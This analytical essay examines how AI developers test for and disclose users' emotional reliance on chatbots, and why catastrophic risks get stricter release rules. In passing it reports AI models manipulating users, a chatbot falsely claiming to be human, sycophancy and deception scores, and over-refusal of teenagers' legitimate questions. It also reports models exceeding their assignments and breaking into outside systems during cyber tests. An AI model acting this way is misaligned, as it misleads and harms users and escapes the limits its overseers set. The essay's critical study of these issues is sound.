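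To see whether Claude made people feel worse, Anthropic compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three, in conversations with at least six user messages. On average, users ended slightly more positive than they began. Anthropic was reassured to find no clear negative spirals but did not claim that the change lasted. It also noted that people often start by describing a problem and discuss it more neutrally later, which would produce the same pattern even if Claude had no effect.

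A more positive tone is weak evidence against emotional reliance, because habitually turning to a chatbot for comfort would produce it too. A user might feel better after every evening with the chatbot and still lose touch with her sister. Anthropic also instructed the tone classifier to ignore the subject of the conversation, and the prompt in its appendix gives "I feel such peace thinking about death" as an example of a positive message. If a distressed user became calm after deciding to die, the classifier could record an improvement.

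### What the counts leave out

The study analyzed individual conversations from 13 days in April 2025. Its random sample contained, on average, no more than 1.15 conversations per user in each affective category. Anthropic reported this to show that a few very heavy users had not driven the results. But because the researchers rarely saw the same person twice, they could not tell whether someone talked to Claude every night or only on one bad evening.

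Anthropic acknowledged that it had not followed users over time or analysed individual users, which made emotional dependency difficult to study. It had also not yet examined whether positive conversations might lead to dependency, which it called "a critical question". It named emotional dependency as a pattern it wanted to discourage, and planned to use data from future studies to understand what "extreme" emotional use looks like. It gave no date or measure for this commitment.

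Anthropic could partly close the gap by linking each user's conversations under a code and publishing only totals, such as the share of users who seek company from Claude on most nights. That would require tracking individuals more closely than the study did, and some users might object. It would still miss life outside the chat, which only users or the people around them could describe. If Marta never mentions that she turned down a dinner, analyzing her messages won't reveal it, and if she spends half her evenings with another company's chatbot, Anthropic will see only half of the habit.

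### The 2026 studies

In January 2026 Anthropic published a larger study, of about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations, that came closer to answering the question it had left open. Anthropic looked for conversations that could weaken users' judgement or autonomy by distorting their beliefs about reality, distorting their values, or leading them to act against those values. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that a partner is manipulative and write a message for the user to send unchanged. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

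The researchers also counted signs of attachment to Claude, one of several factors that might make such distortion more likely. They found severe signs in roughly one conversation in 1,200. OpenAI's estimates of heightened attachment use different units and definitions, so they can't be used to determine which company's users are more attached. The study measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because the researchers could not see what users did after a conversation ended.

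Two of its results make the problem look harder to manage. Users tended to rate potentially harmful conversations more highly than others, much as OpenAI was misled by approving feedback before its April 2025 update. These conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic could not determine why, though a change in who uses Claude could explain part of the rise.

Anthropic also reviewed one million Claude conversations and found that about 6% involved requests for personal advice, such as whether to take a job or leave a relationship, according to a summary from the University of Michigan. Health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26% and relationships for 12%. The 6% isn't directly comparable with the 2.9% reported for emotional use in 2025, because the later study also counted questions about money and other practical matters. The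 finding suggests that many people consult Claude about choices they might otherwise discuss with a friend.

### Why the studies have little effect on releases

The studies contain much that the cards lack. The June 2025 appendix includes the sample size, the full prompts and the results of the human checks, so another company could repeat much of the method on its own data. The September 2026 card contains no estimate of how often users seek companionship from Claude or show signs of attachment to it. Anthropic cites neither the June 2025 study nor the January 2026 one in the card's mental health and audit sections, and sets no limit based on them.

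Anthropic cannot decide whether to release a new model from a study of past use alone. The June study used conversations from before Claude Opus 4 came out, and an unreleased model has no real conversations to count. But Anthropic could use the results to design tests, such as simulating a user who comes for career advice and gradually starts seeking company, and checking whether the model encourages the change. It could also repeat the count after each release and publish the result in the next card.

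Transluce, an independent evaluator, has already used anonymised information from Anthropic and OpenAI about real mental health conversations to make the simulated users in its own test more realistic. The test covered suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania.

The mental health tests in the cards influence releases more than the studies do, since Anthropic rewrote the claude.ai system prompt in response to the test results before launching Fable 5.1. But Anthropic stated no score below which it would have delayed the launch. For biological weapons, by contrast, the Fable 5.1 card compares the model with capability thresholds Anthropic had defined in advance.

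## 2025 and 2026: Google, Meta, xAI and the companion apps

Google has set a capability threshold for harmful manipulation, which concerns models that people could misuse to change others' beliefs and behaviour. It does not cover a user like Marta, who gradually becomes dependent without anyone trying to manipulate her. Meta's safety framework covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. xAI has published scores for sycophancy and dishonesty, and it also offers romantic companion characters. Character.AI and Replika, which make companion apps, do not appear to publish system cards.

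### How Google defines and tests harmful manipulation

Google publishes short model cards, as well as longer reports that give the full results of its tests for severe risks. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists 16 Gemini model cards that the company published or updated between February and early November 2026.

The cards can be brief about everyday harms. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, from December 2025, reports that the model matched or outperformed its predecessor on content safety, including child safety, and that testers who looked beyond Google's strict policies "found no egregious concerns". A chatbot that was glad to hear Marta had cancelled dinner would probably break no strict policy, so only the testers' finding could cover her case, and it doesn't show whether anyone looked for dependence.

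Google relied on its Gemini 3 Pro results to assess severe risks from Flash, reasoning that the less capable model was unlikely to reach a threshold that Pro had not. That reasoning works better for weapons risks than it would for emotional reliance, because a chatbot doesn't need expert knowledge to become someone's only company. Far more people may also use a cheap, fast model.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework as a "Critical Capability Level", the company's term for a capability threshold. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts and additional severe harm could reasonably follow. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted a company representative on new tests, some with human participants.

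Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes these tests. For the main one, Google recruited 610 people in the UK through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Of these, 421 discussed an assigned topic with a chatbot that Google had instructed to persuade them of a set position and allowed to use manipulative techniques. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Participants rated their opinion on a numerical scale before and after, and Google recorded whether they were willing to donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

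On most measures, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro influenced people more than the flashcards did. Google found no significant difference between the two models, and neither came near the alert threshold, which is set below the capability threshold to give early warning. Google therefore judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the capability threshold. The model had not reached any of the framework's other thresholds either, so Google considered it acceptable to release.

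Google's study measured an effect on people, which OpenAI's safe-response rates do not. But it compared the chatbot with flashcards, which are easier to outperform because they can't answer objections. OpenAI's 2024 persuasion study compared its model with human speakers, who were more persuasive. Google's study could also have missed a fairly large difference between the two Gemini models. If half of the 421 people talked to each model and about half of them changed their views, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least around 14 percentage points.

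In a second test, Google counted attempts at manipulation instead of successes. A chatbot played a user with a decision to make, and an automated system looked for manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. Gemini 3 Pro used such cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when Google had asked it only to help the user decide. Google saw no evidence that this made the model more effective, and said it would keep monitoring the behaviour and explore further mitigations. Google judges models against its threshold mainly by the human study, so a model can use manipulative cues more often and still pass.

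*Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade someone, while recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied with requests on extreme topics such as radicalisation.

Google has since expanded its reporting on manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has about 15 pages on the subject, more than it has on either cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. However, its chapter on safeguards against misuse has sections on cyberattacks and weapons but none on manipulation.

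### Why changing a belief differs from fostering dependence

Suppose a fraudster's chatbot persuades a retired teacher to move his savings to a fake fund. One conversation is enough, and the teacher has no wish to talk to the chatbot again. The chatbot has changed his beliefs and behaviour without making him dependent on it. Marta's chatbot, by contrast, may never argue for anything, and all its remarks about her sister may be fair. If she took part in Google's study, her opinion on the assigned topic might not change, yet she might want to talk to the chatbot again the next evening. To detect that, Google would have to follow participants for weeks and ask whom they turn to when they are upset.

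Marta's case also involves no misuse, because she is using an ordinary product in an ordinary way. Google classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* kept that classification, which fits the fraudster but not Marta.

Google's definition could cover dependence. The company draws on earlier research that separates damage to a person's ability to decide freely from the resulting harm, which may be economic, physical, psychological or societal. Google applies its framework only to the resulting harm, because the framework is about capabilities. Widespread dependence would be a psychological harm, and Marta's behaviour has changed. But Google looks for severe harm in high-stakes contexts, and an evening at home doesn't obviously qualify, even if millions of people spend their evenings as Marta does.

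The two risks can also reinforce each other. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may find its advice harder to dismiss than a Prolific participant talking to it for the first time would. A study of first conversations may therefore understate how persuasive a model is to the people most attached to it.

Google could easily adapt its second test to look for dependence. The simulated user might be deciding whether to go to a friend's party or stay in and chat with the model, and the grader could count the replies that favour staying in. Google already runs a version of the test without telling the model to persuade, and that version is the relevant one for dependence.

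### Meta's reports and its characters

Meta's framework doesn't govern harms of this kind because it covers only catastrophic risks. The *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a large language model that powers the Meta AI assistant, covers catastrophic risks first, then content safety and the model's behaviour. Meta considers those two topics relevant to safety but outside the framework's catastrophic domains. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version built for deeper reasoning, lists those domains as chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

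The boundary affects what can hold back a release. According to Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), the model reached the framework's "high risk" level before Meta added safeguards. Meta released it on the grounds that the safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every domain. Meta could also delay a launch because of a poor result on the model's behaviour, but that would be a matter of judgement, since its published condition for release does not cover such results.

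A framework for mass harm can reasonably leave out loneliness, but companionship is a large part of Meta's plans for AI. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, thinks AI friends and therapists can help people who feel more alone than they would like. Meta advertised its AI app as an assistant that "remembers context and is personalized to you". OpenAI's 2024 system card had linked this kind of memory to dependence.

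Much of what the public knows about the rules for Meta's chatbot characters comes from a leak. In 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta policy and reported on a New Jersey man who died on his way to New York to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies*, Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society noted that the chatbot had insisted it was a real woman and suggested meeting in person. Meta's policy did not explicitly restrict either behavior.

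Tests of the underlying model might not have revealed this behaviour, since a company gives each character its own identity and manner on top of the model. Meta had made much the same argument in 2022, when it proposed cards for whole systems. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Advanced AI*, Meta promised that its new reports would show where its evaluations had fallen short. A separate report on the characters would let outsiders see whether Meta had tested them for claiming to be human or pressing users to meet.

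An outside tester, Common Sense Media, reported that Meta AI regularly missed signs that teenagers were in crisis and also refused legitimate questions about friendships and emotional support. A score that counts only disallowed replies would include the first failure but not the second, even though a lonely teenager who asks how to make friends needs an answer.

### xAI's scores and its romantic companions

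xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, as Nolan reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025). In the same month it added animated companions to the Grok app, among them Ani, a flirtatious young woman. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, applies a framework for "severe, large-scale harms" and considers two main sources of them, malicious use and loss of control. A user's attachment to Ani fits neither category.

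Three months later, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reported scores for deception and sycophancy, which it treats as "concerning propensities". Lower scores are better, and both were worse than the previous model's. The sycophancy score rose from 0.07 to 0.19 in the "thinking" version and 0.23 in the other, according to Gizmodo's *They Updated Grok. It’s Very Eager to Please*. The deception rate rose from 0.43 to 0.49 and 0.46, respectively.

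The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* contrasts these results with xAI's publicity for Grok 4.1, which highlighted the model's top scores on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, and its sympathetic reply to someone who missed their cat. The Decoder suggests that greater empathy may bring more sycophancy, but the fact that both changed in the same update doesn't show that one caused the other.

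xAI gave readers an unfavourable comparison with its own previous model, which is more than many cards offer. But the score is a poor guide to emotional reliance, since Ani could correct every mistake a user makes and still beg him not to go out.

xAI has also had something close to a release rule on behaviour. Its framework set a limit of 50% for dishonest answers on MASK, a test of 1,000 questions, and the thinking version of Grok 4.1 was one percentage point below that. An earlier model had already exceeded the limit. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a week after publishing the framework, xAI announced the release of Grok Code Fast 1, which had a rate of 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4, and that it was meant for coding and unlikely to see wide use as a general assistant.

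This reasoning makes some sense. The same behaviour does different damage in a coding tool and in a late-night conversation, so a single limit for every product will be too strict for some and too lax for others. But purpose can justify additional limits as well as exemptions. By xAI's own reasoning, a character designed for romance needs tests of attachment that a coding model does not.

xAI's later cards cover more ground. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), from April, includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, a risk that the European Union's code of practice for AI developers also names. By August xAI was reporting results on self-harm. Five days after the date of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), it corrected its self-harm and MASK results and recorded the corrections in a changelog. Anyone who had quoted the first figures could see that they had changed. OpenAI gave readers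 no such help when its scores for GPT-5 Instant changed between cards.

Minors may also be able to use the companions. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and criticised its age verification. Apple's app store listed the Grok app as suitable from age 13.

### What Character.AI and Replika publish instead

Character.AI lets people talk to many invented characters, while Replika gives each user a companion of their own. Each has had tens of millions of users, according to AI Frontiers. Their public material is mostly safety pages, product announcements and statements about research.

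Character.AI has a Safety Center on its website, last updated on 12 May 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Character.AI Safety Center* (2026). In March 2025 the company introduced Parental Insights, which lets users under 18 send a parent a weekly report on their activity. THE Journal's *Character.AI Rolls Out New Parental Insights Feature Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) explains that parents cannot see the conversations themselves. In November 2025 Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s.

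The weekly reports show that Character.AI can follow one person's use over time, which Anthropic did not do in its June 2025 study. Character.AI could publish aggregate figures from the same records, such as the share of users whose activity keeps rising for three months. Activity alone would not identify emotional reliance, but if that share grew, outsiders would have a reason to ask for user surveys.

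Outside groups have supplied much of the evidence. Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) examined "therapist" characters on Character.AI and called the company's protections "too little, too late". It argued that settings and design choices matter as well as what the chatbots write, which is another reason to report on both the product and the model.

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, went further and required companies to answer detailed questions about how they protected children. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* covers Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI between July and September 2025. eSafety found that most of the four did not refer users who discussed suicide or self-harm to suitable support services. The companies' answers concern child protection more than emotional reliance, but they show that a regulator can obtain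 information the companies had not volunteered.

Replika was not among the four. Its founder discussed the risks in a MindSite News interview, *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). Asked about harms such as isolation, the founder agreed that there was "a big risk", as with any technology, and compared the technology to a knife, which can be used to kill someone or make a salad. The founder said Replika was measuring its effects and working with researchers, and cited a study with Harvard as evidence that it can reduce loneliness.

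Reducing loneliness would be a benefit, but a user may depend on Replika because it makes them feel less lonely.

Research on one version of a companion also becomes dated. Replika's founder described an unreleased version, now in testing, that can find connections in more data than any person could see. If that version knows its users better, it may comfort them more and also be harder to leave. A study of an earlier version could not determine which effect is larger, but a report with each major update could at least show whether the company had investigated.

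### The developers compared

The table below covers only emotional reliance, so it does not count Google's manipulation tests or xAI's sycophancy scores. A company marked "None found" may have tested for emotional reliance but kept the results private, or published them outside the material used for this comparison.

| Developer | Named? | Measured? | Number published? | Compared with previous model? | Tied to a release rule? |
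|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes, in tests and real use | Yes | Yes | None found |
| Anthropic | Yes, in studies of use | Signs of attachment, in a 2026 study | Yes, in that study | None found | None found |
| Google | None found | None found; tests harmful manipulation | None found | None found | None found; has a threshold for manipulation |
| Meta | None found | None found; reports on model behaviour | None found | None found | None found |
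| xAI | None found | None found; tests sycophancy and self-harm | None found | None found | None found; has had a limit on dishonesty |
| Character.AI | None found | None found; offers activity reports to parents | None found | None found | None found |
| Replika | Founder acknowledged a risk of isolation | Founder says it measures effects on users | None found | None found | None found |

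## How the same cards treat catastrophic capabilities, and whether the difference is justified

Several developers have release rules that cover weapons and cyberattacks, but none appears to have one that covers emotional reliance. The contrast is clearest within a single card, where a company tests the same model for both kinds of risk.

OpenAI summarised the GPT-6 Astra card in a seven-point safety overview, which it called the most important things to know about the launch. The overview opens with the model's Critical rating for cybersecurity, then covers jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals), alignment, monitoring and the model's behaviour in workplace software. None of the points mentions emotional reliance. The closest is a remark that Astra applies age-appropriate boundaries more consistently for users under 18. Astra had improved on its predecessor's emotional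 reliance score, so OpenAI wasn't hiding a bad result, and it did disclose in the overview that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor.

### Two standards in one card

The table below shows how OpenAI handled the two kinds of risk in the full card.

| | Biological weapons and cyberattacks | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Defined threshold | High and Critical levels, with scores that suggest a model has reached them | None stated; compared with the previous model |
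| Effort to draw out the worst case | Versions trained not to refuse, long runs, many attempts | Simulated users who try to provoke bad replies |
| Human baseline | Scores of specialists on several biology tests | None reported |
| Outside testers | SecureBio, Irregular and four private red-teaming firms | None reported |
| Named decision-maker | Safety Advisory Group recommends, OpenAI's leadership decides | None named |
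| Required safeguards | Yes, before release and, at the Critical level, during development | Training rules, break reminders and parental tools, none triggered by a score |
| Monitoring after release | Automated scanning of all conversations, with action against accounts | No published rate or trigger for action |

The lack of a threshold changes what OpenAI does when the evidence is unclear. For biology, it ran four tests of laboratory troubleshooting, each with a score that would suggest danger. On three of the tests, that score was roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile would get. Astra exceeded the danger score on three of the four tests. OpenAI suspected that two of the tests had become too easy to be informative and said further studies might change its conclusion, but it treated the model as High risk as a precaution.

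OpenAI made the opposite choice under similar uncertainty in May 2026. It released GPT-5.5 Instant despite the model's worse score on the emotional reliance test, reasoning that the difference was not statistically significant.

OpenAI also tries harder to find the worst a model can do with weapons than with emotional reliance. When Astra refused questions in a biology test, OpenAI calculated a second score that counted the refusals as correct answers. On one multiple-choice test, this raised the result from 63% to 90%, past the danger score of 80%. OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), still treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model might do in real use. By contrast, OpenAI ran the emotional reliance test for users under 18 with the protections for teenagers switched on.

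For adults, the simulated users do try to provoke bad replies, but OpenAI reports only the average share of replies that stay within policy. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts a model as successful only if it withstands every attempt, and shows how the success rate changes as attempts increase. Suppose a model encourages Marta, the invented translator, to stay at home on one evening in a hundred. Its average is 99%, but its chance of having no lapses in 90 winter evenings is only about 40%. One lapse would probably do her little harm, so the number of lapses over a season would be more useful than a strict pass or fail.

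The human baselines help readers interpret the biology scores. On one virology test, 36 experts averaged 22%, while Astra scored 56%. But nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a counsellor or a friend would do better or worse than Astra's 0.96 on emotional reliance in the same conversations.

Outside testers sometimes find problems that a company's own tests miss. OpenAI planted tempting but forbidden targets in a difficult cyber test, and Astra never attacked them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then built its own simulated cyber challenges, and Astra took malicious actions beyond its assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500. OpenAI published both sets of results, but the card reports no outside tests of emotional reliance. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded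 assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. One of them, Transluce, has already built a mental health test, so it would be well placed to examine emotional reliance if OpenAI widened the assignment.

Naming a decision-maker is a smaller advantage. OpenAI's top leadership appoints company leaders to the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, and can overrule or bypass the group. A committee of the board can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. Outsiders therefore know whose judgement to question, although the oversight is not independent. OpenAI does not say who reviewed Astra's emotional reliance results, or whether a poor result could have delayed the launch.

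Because of the cyber rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had already paused some training for two weeks after earlier models, during a cyber test, broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also warned users that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20%.

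OpenAI had said in its framework that when a model reached the Critical level, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Outsiders can therefore argue about whether a partial pause satisfied that rule, but no score on emotional reliance would oblige OpenAI to pause anything.

OpenAI also assesses cyber risk across a whole campaign, because an attacker can combine individually permissible steps into something harmful. It may restrict an account that shows a pattern of escalation. Restricting Marta's account would be the wrong response, but OpenAI could use the same method to learn how often patterns like hers occur.

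Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows a similar but less sharp split. Anthropic set thresholds in advance for biological weapons but no minimum score for its mental health tests. The results of those tests still led Anthropic to add a safeguard before launch by rewriting the instructions on its chat site, though no rule required it to.

### What developers publish more generally

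Two surveys suggest that the pattern extends well beyond these two cards. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 183 sources of post-release evaluations for evidence on matters such as bias, privacy, environmental costs and labour practices. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time on bias and environmental impact. Outside researchers covered bias and harmful content more thoroughly. Interviews with developers indicated that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator.

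Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps by testing a model for bias. But only developers can count how many users talk to it every night, so that figure may go unreported if they give emotional reliance low priority.

Wan, Klyman and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The researchers had added indicators and companies, so the fall doesn't mean every developer became more secretive. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing resources, and the use and effects of their models. Estimating emotional reliance requires information about use and effects.

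### How a risk enters a safety framework

Much of the difference within the Astra card comes from an earlier decision about which risks belong in OpenAI's framework. In April 2025 the company published five criteria, and it tracks a capability and prepares safeguards for it only if the risk meets all five.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Plausible | The company can "identify a causal pathway for a severe harm" |
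| Measurable | Tests can "closely track the potential for the severe harm" |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would create severe harm |
| Net new | The outcome "cannot currently be realized as described" with the tools of about 2021 |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | The harm is "immediately felt", or "inevitable due to a lack of feasible measures to remediate" |

A harm meets the last criterion if it is sudden or if nobody could feasibly remedy it. Emotional reliance is not sudden, so it would have to count as irremediable.

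Whether the harm can be remedied depends on whether we mean the harm to one person or to users as a group. If Marta gives up the chatbot in spring, she may win back her sister, but a user who has died by suicide can't recover. For users as a group, a developer can usually change the product before more people come to harm. OpenAI's wording refers to the "outcome", which could mean either the individual's loss or the wider problem. If it means the wider problem, the wording excludes almost any harm that builds up slowly enough for a company to notice and respond.

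OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The harm does not have to come from a single event, so a gradual harm could be large enough. If chatbots cost 15 million people $20,000 each in lost earnings and treatment over ten years, the total would be $300 billion, enough to count as severe. However many people it affected, this harm could still fail the last criterion, because the losses built up gradually and the developer could have intervened along the way.

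Emotional reliance might also fail the "net new" criterion, since people were forming attachments to chatbots before 2021. But OpenAI's wording allows for an old harm on a new scale, and no chatbot then had an audience close to the size of ChatGPT's.

The framework also suits capabilities better than emotional reliance. A capability threshold is defined by what a model could do, whereas OpenAI's emotional reliance test checks whether a reply breaks a content policy. Users may become more attached to an older, affectionate model than to a more capable but blander one, as the protests over GPT-4o suggested. Attachment doesn't become dangerous at a particular level of capability, so a developer would need a different kind of threshold, such as the share of users whose contact with other people declines.

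OpenAI created a second tier, called Research Categories, for capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. It promises to develop its account of the danger these pose, work on better tests and publish summaries where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into this tier in April 2025. It did not put emotional reliance there, though it could have done so without committing to any release rule.

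### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

The same revision removed persuasion, the only psychological risk that OpenAI had tied to a release rule. Persuasion was in the first version of the framework, which OpenAI (2023) described as a way to protect against "catastrophic risks posed by increasingly powerful models". OpenAI had also measured it in GPT-4o with human comparison groups.

OpenAI explained the change by saying that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". It did not specify which of the five criteria they failed. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead rely on its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigns, and investigations of misuse.

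In its explanation of the framework, OpenAI also wrote that it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional wellbeing, and linked to its research on affective use. It therefore knew about the subject when it revised the framework and chose to handle it elsewhere. Nine days later it began rolling out the sycophantic update to GPT-4o, and no release test was designed to catch the sycophancy.

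Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that OpenAI no longer regarded mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Its models had not become less persuasive, and recent ones had already reached the "medium" level, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). OpenAI removed that level in the same revision because it had not been used in decisions.

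A critical essay, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concludes that only the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion could explain the exclusion of persuasion. It traces that requirement to Meta, whose framework OpenAI acknowledges as an influence. The essay accepts part of the reasoning, since a company that can deal with a harm after it starts has less need to prepare for it in advance. But persuasion might be hard to reverse because the people affected would have been persuaded not to reverse it.

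That objection also applies to emotional reliance. The most obvious remedy is to remove the model, but when OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, some users protested because they were attached to it. Their attachment also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to restore it.

Google added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own, although Google's definition doesn't cover dependence. OpenAI's criteria may change again. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but Constantin reported that by August OpenAI was rewriting it because of Astra's cyber abilities.

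### The case for treating the risks differently

The best argument for stricter rules on weapons is that some mistakes can't be undone. No company can recall a pathogen after someone has released it, so a company has to act on forecasts when one failure could kill a million people. A flattering model can be withdrawn, as OpenAI showed within days in April 2025. For reversible harms, waiting for evidence from real use may even be the better policy, since real users reveal more than simulated ones.

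The scale of a single event also matters. Suppose that releasing a model without safeguards creates a one in a thousand chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 1,000 deaths a year, even though in most years nobody dies. A developer that waited for harm to appear in its data would probably see nothing for decades, and then it would be too late to prevent the attack. Google DeepMind says it designed its framework to address risks "in proportion to their severity", which by this reasoning requires treating them unequally.

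Tests for catastrophic capabilities also tend to have clearer answers. A grader can check whether software broke into a system. By contrast, clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI disagreed about roughly a quarter of them. If OpenAI had to stop a launch whenever such a noisy score fell, it would sometimes block a good model by chance. It might also train its models to be cold, since a model that sends every lonely user away would rarely be accused of encouraging dependence, even though some of those users would have benefited from the conversation.

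Delaying a release is also a less dependable safeguard against emotional reliance than against catastrophic capabilities. If OpenAI delays a model that could help to build a weapon, that ability stays out of circulation a little longer. But when a chat model is delayed over emotional reliance, people like Marta keep using the previous one, which may be no better, or switch to a companion app with no published tests.

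Giving every risk equal prominence may also make the worst one hard for readers to find, since some cards run to more than 200 pages. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the gravest risks would "receive attention commensurate with their magnitude". It addresses emotional reliance in other ways. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes parental controls, a council of wellbeing experts and a planned feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These measures may help emotionally attached users more than an extra page in a system card would.

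### The replies

Critics can accept that weapons deserve the strictest rules and still object to how little attention emotional reliance receives. Their first reason is that people already show signs of it. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed heightened attachment, and families have brought dozens of lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for serious harm, though no court has yet decided whether ChatGPT was to blame. Catastrophic misuse is still mostly a forecast, although the Hugging Face break-in showed that cyber abilities can already cause real damage.

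Even a small percentage of ChatGPT users matters because, according to OpenAI, more than 900 million people used it each week in February 2026. If the rate of 0.15% still held, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of heightened attachment. If one in a hundred of those people lost a job, a marriage or their health because of that attachment, 13,500 people would be affected. That is more than the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe harm, if such losses count as grave injury. The one-in-a-hundred rate is hypothetical, and no developer has published a figure that could replace it.

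Commercial incentives are a further reason for concern. A developer earns little by helping someone make a pathogen, so refusing costs it almost nothing, whereas an emotionally attached user returns every evening and may pay for a subscription. OpenAI denies that it measures success by time spent, but its 2024 card linked dependence to features, such as memory, that also make the product attractive. Outsiders have more reason to ask for proof when a company benefits from the behaviour in question. Cyber skills are commercially valuable too, and OpenAI accepted delays and extra costs to restrict them. But it did so under a written rule, and no such rule counters the commercial pressure on emotional reliance.

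The argument that tests for catastrophic capabilities are clearer is weaker than it looks, because those tests are imperfect too. For each of three new biology tests, OpenAI wrote that setting a threshold "is difficult", then set a preliminary one after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It retired another biology test partly because a variable name had revealed to some versions of the model how many correct answers to expect. OpenAI uses these tests while it improves them, and it could do the same for emotional reliance by asking 14 clinicians what score would worry them and publishing the answer as provisional.

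Readers' limited attention doesn't justify much of the difference either. Astra's overview could have reported the improvement in the emotional reliance score in one sentence, and a table heading had room for the number of test conversations.

The arguments support a strict rule for weapons and a looser one for emotional reliance. A fall in the emotional reliance score need not stop a launch. It could lead to a larger test, a review by outside clinicians or a slower rollout, all of which cost far less than pausing the training of a frontier model. Irreversibility and scale explain why OpenAI shouldn't treat emotional reliance like Marta's as strictly as a pathogen, but they don't explain why it states no result that would lead it to act.

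### The facts in dispute

This disagreement is partly about values, such as how many broken friendships are as bad as one death, but much of it is about facts that someone could investigate.

The most important unknown is how many attached users come to serious harm that they would otherwise have avoided. If nearly all of the 0.15% of users OpenAI reports as attached were already lonely and find comfort in the chatbot, the current treatment of emotional reliance is roughly adequate. If even a few percent of them lose relationships or health because of the chatbot, the total harm rivals that of the disasters in the framework.

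The two sides also make different assumptions about recovery. Defenders of the asymmetry treat attachment as reversible because developers can change the product. But changing a model doesn't repair a marriage that the attachment damaged, and losing a familiar model may itself cause distress. A developer could learn much about recovery by surveying consenting users before it retires a model and again six months later.

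The probability of a catastrophe is even harder to establish. In the example above, lowering the estimated yearly chance of an attack from one in a thousand to one in a million reduces the expected deaths from 1,000 to one. Past events can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, and the safeguards may be the reason no attack has happened.

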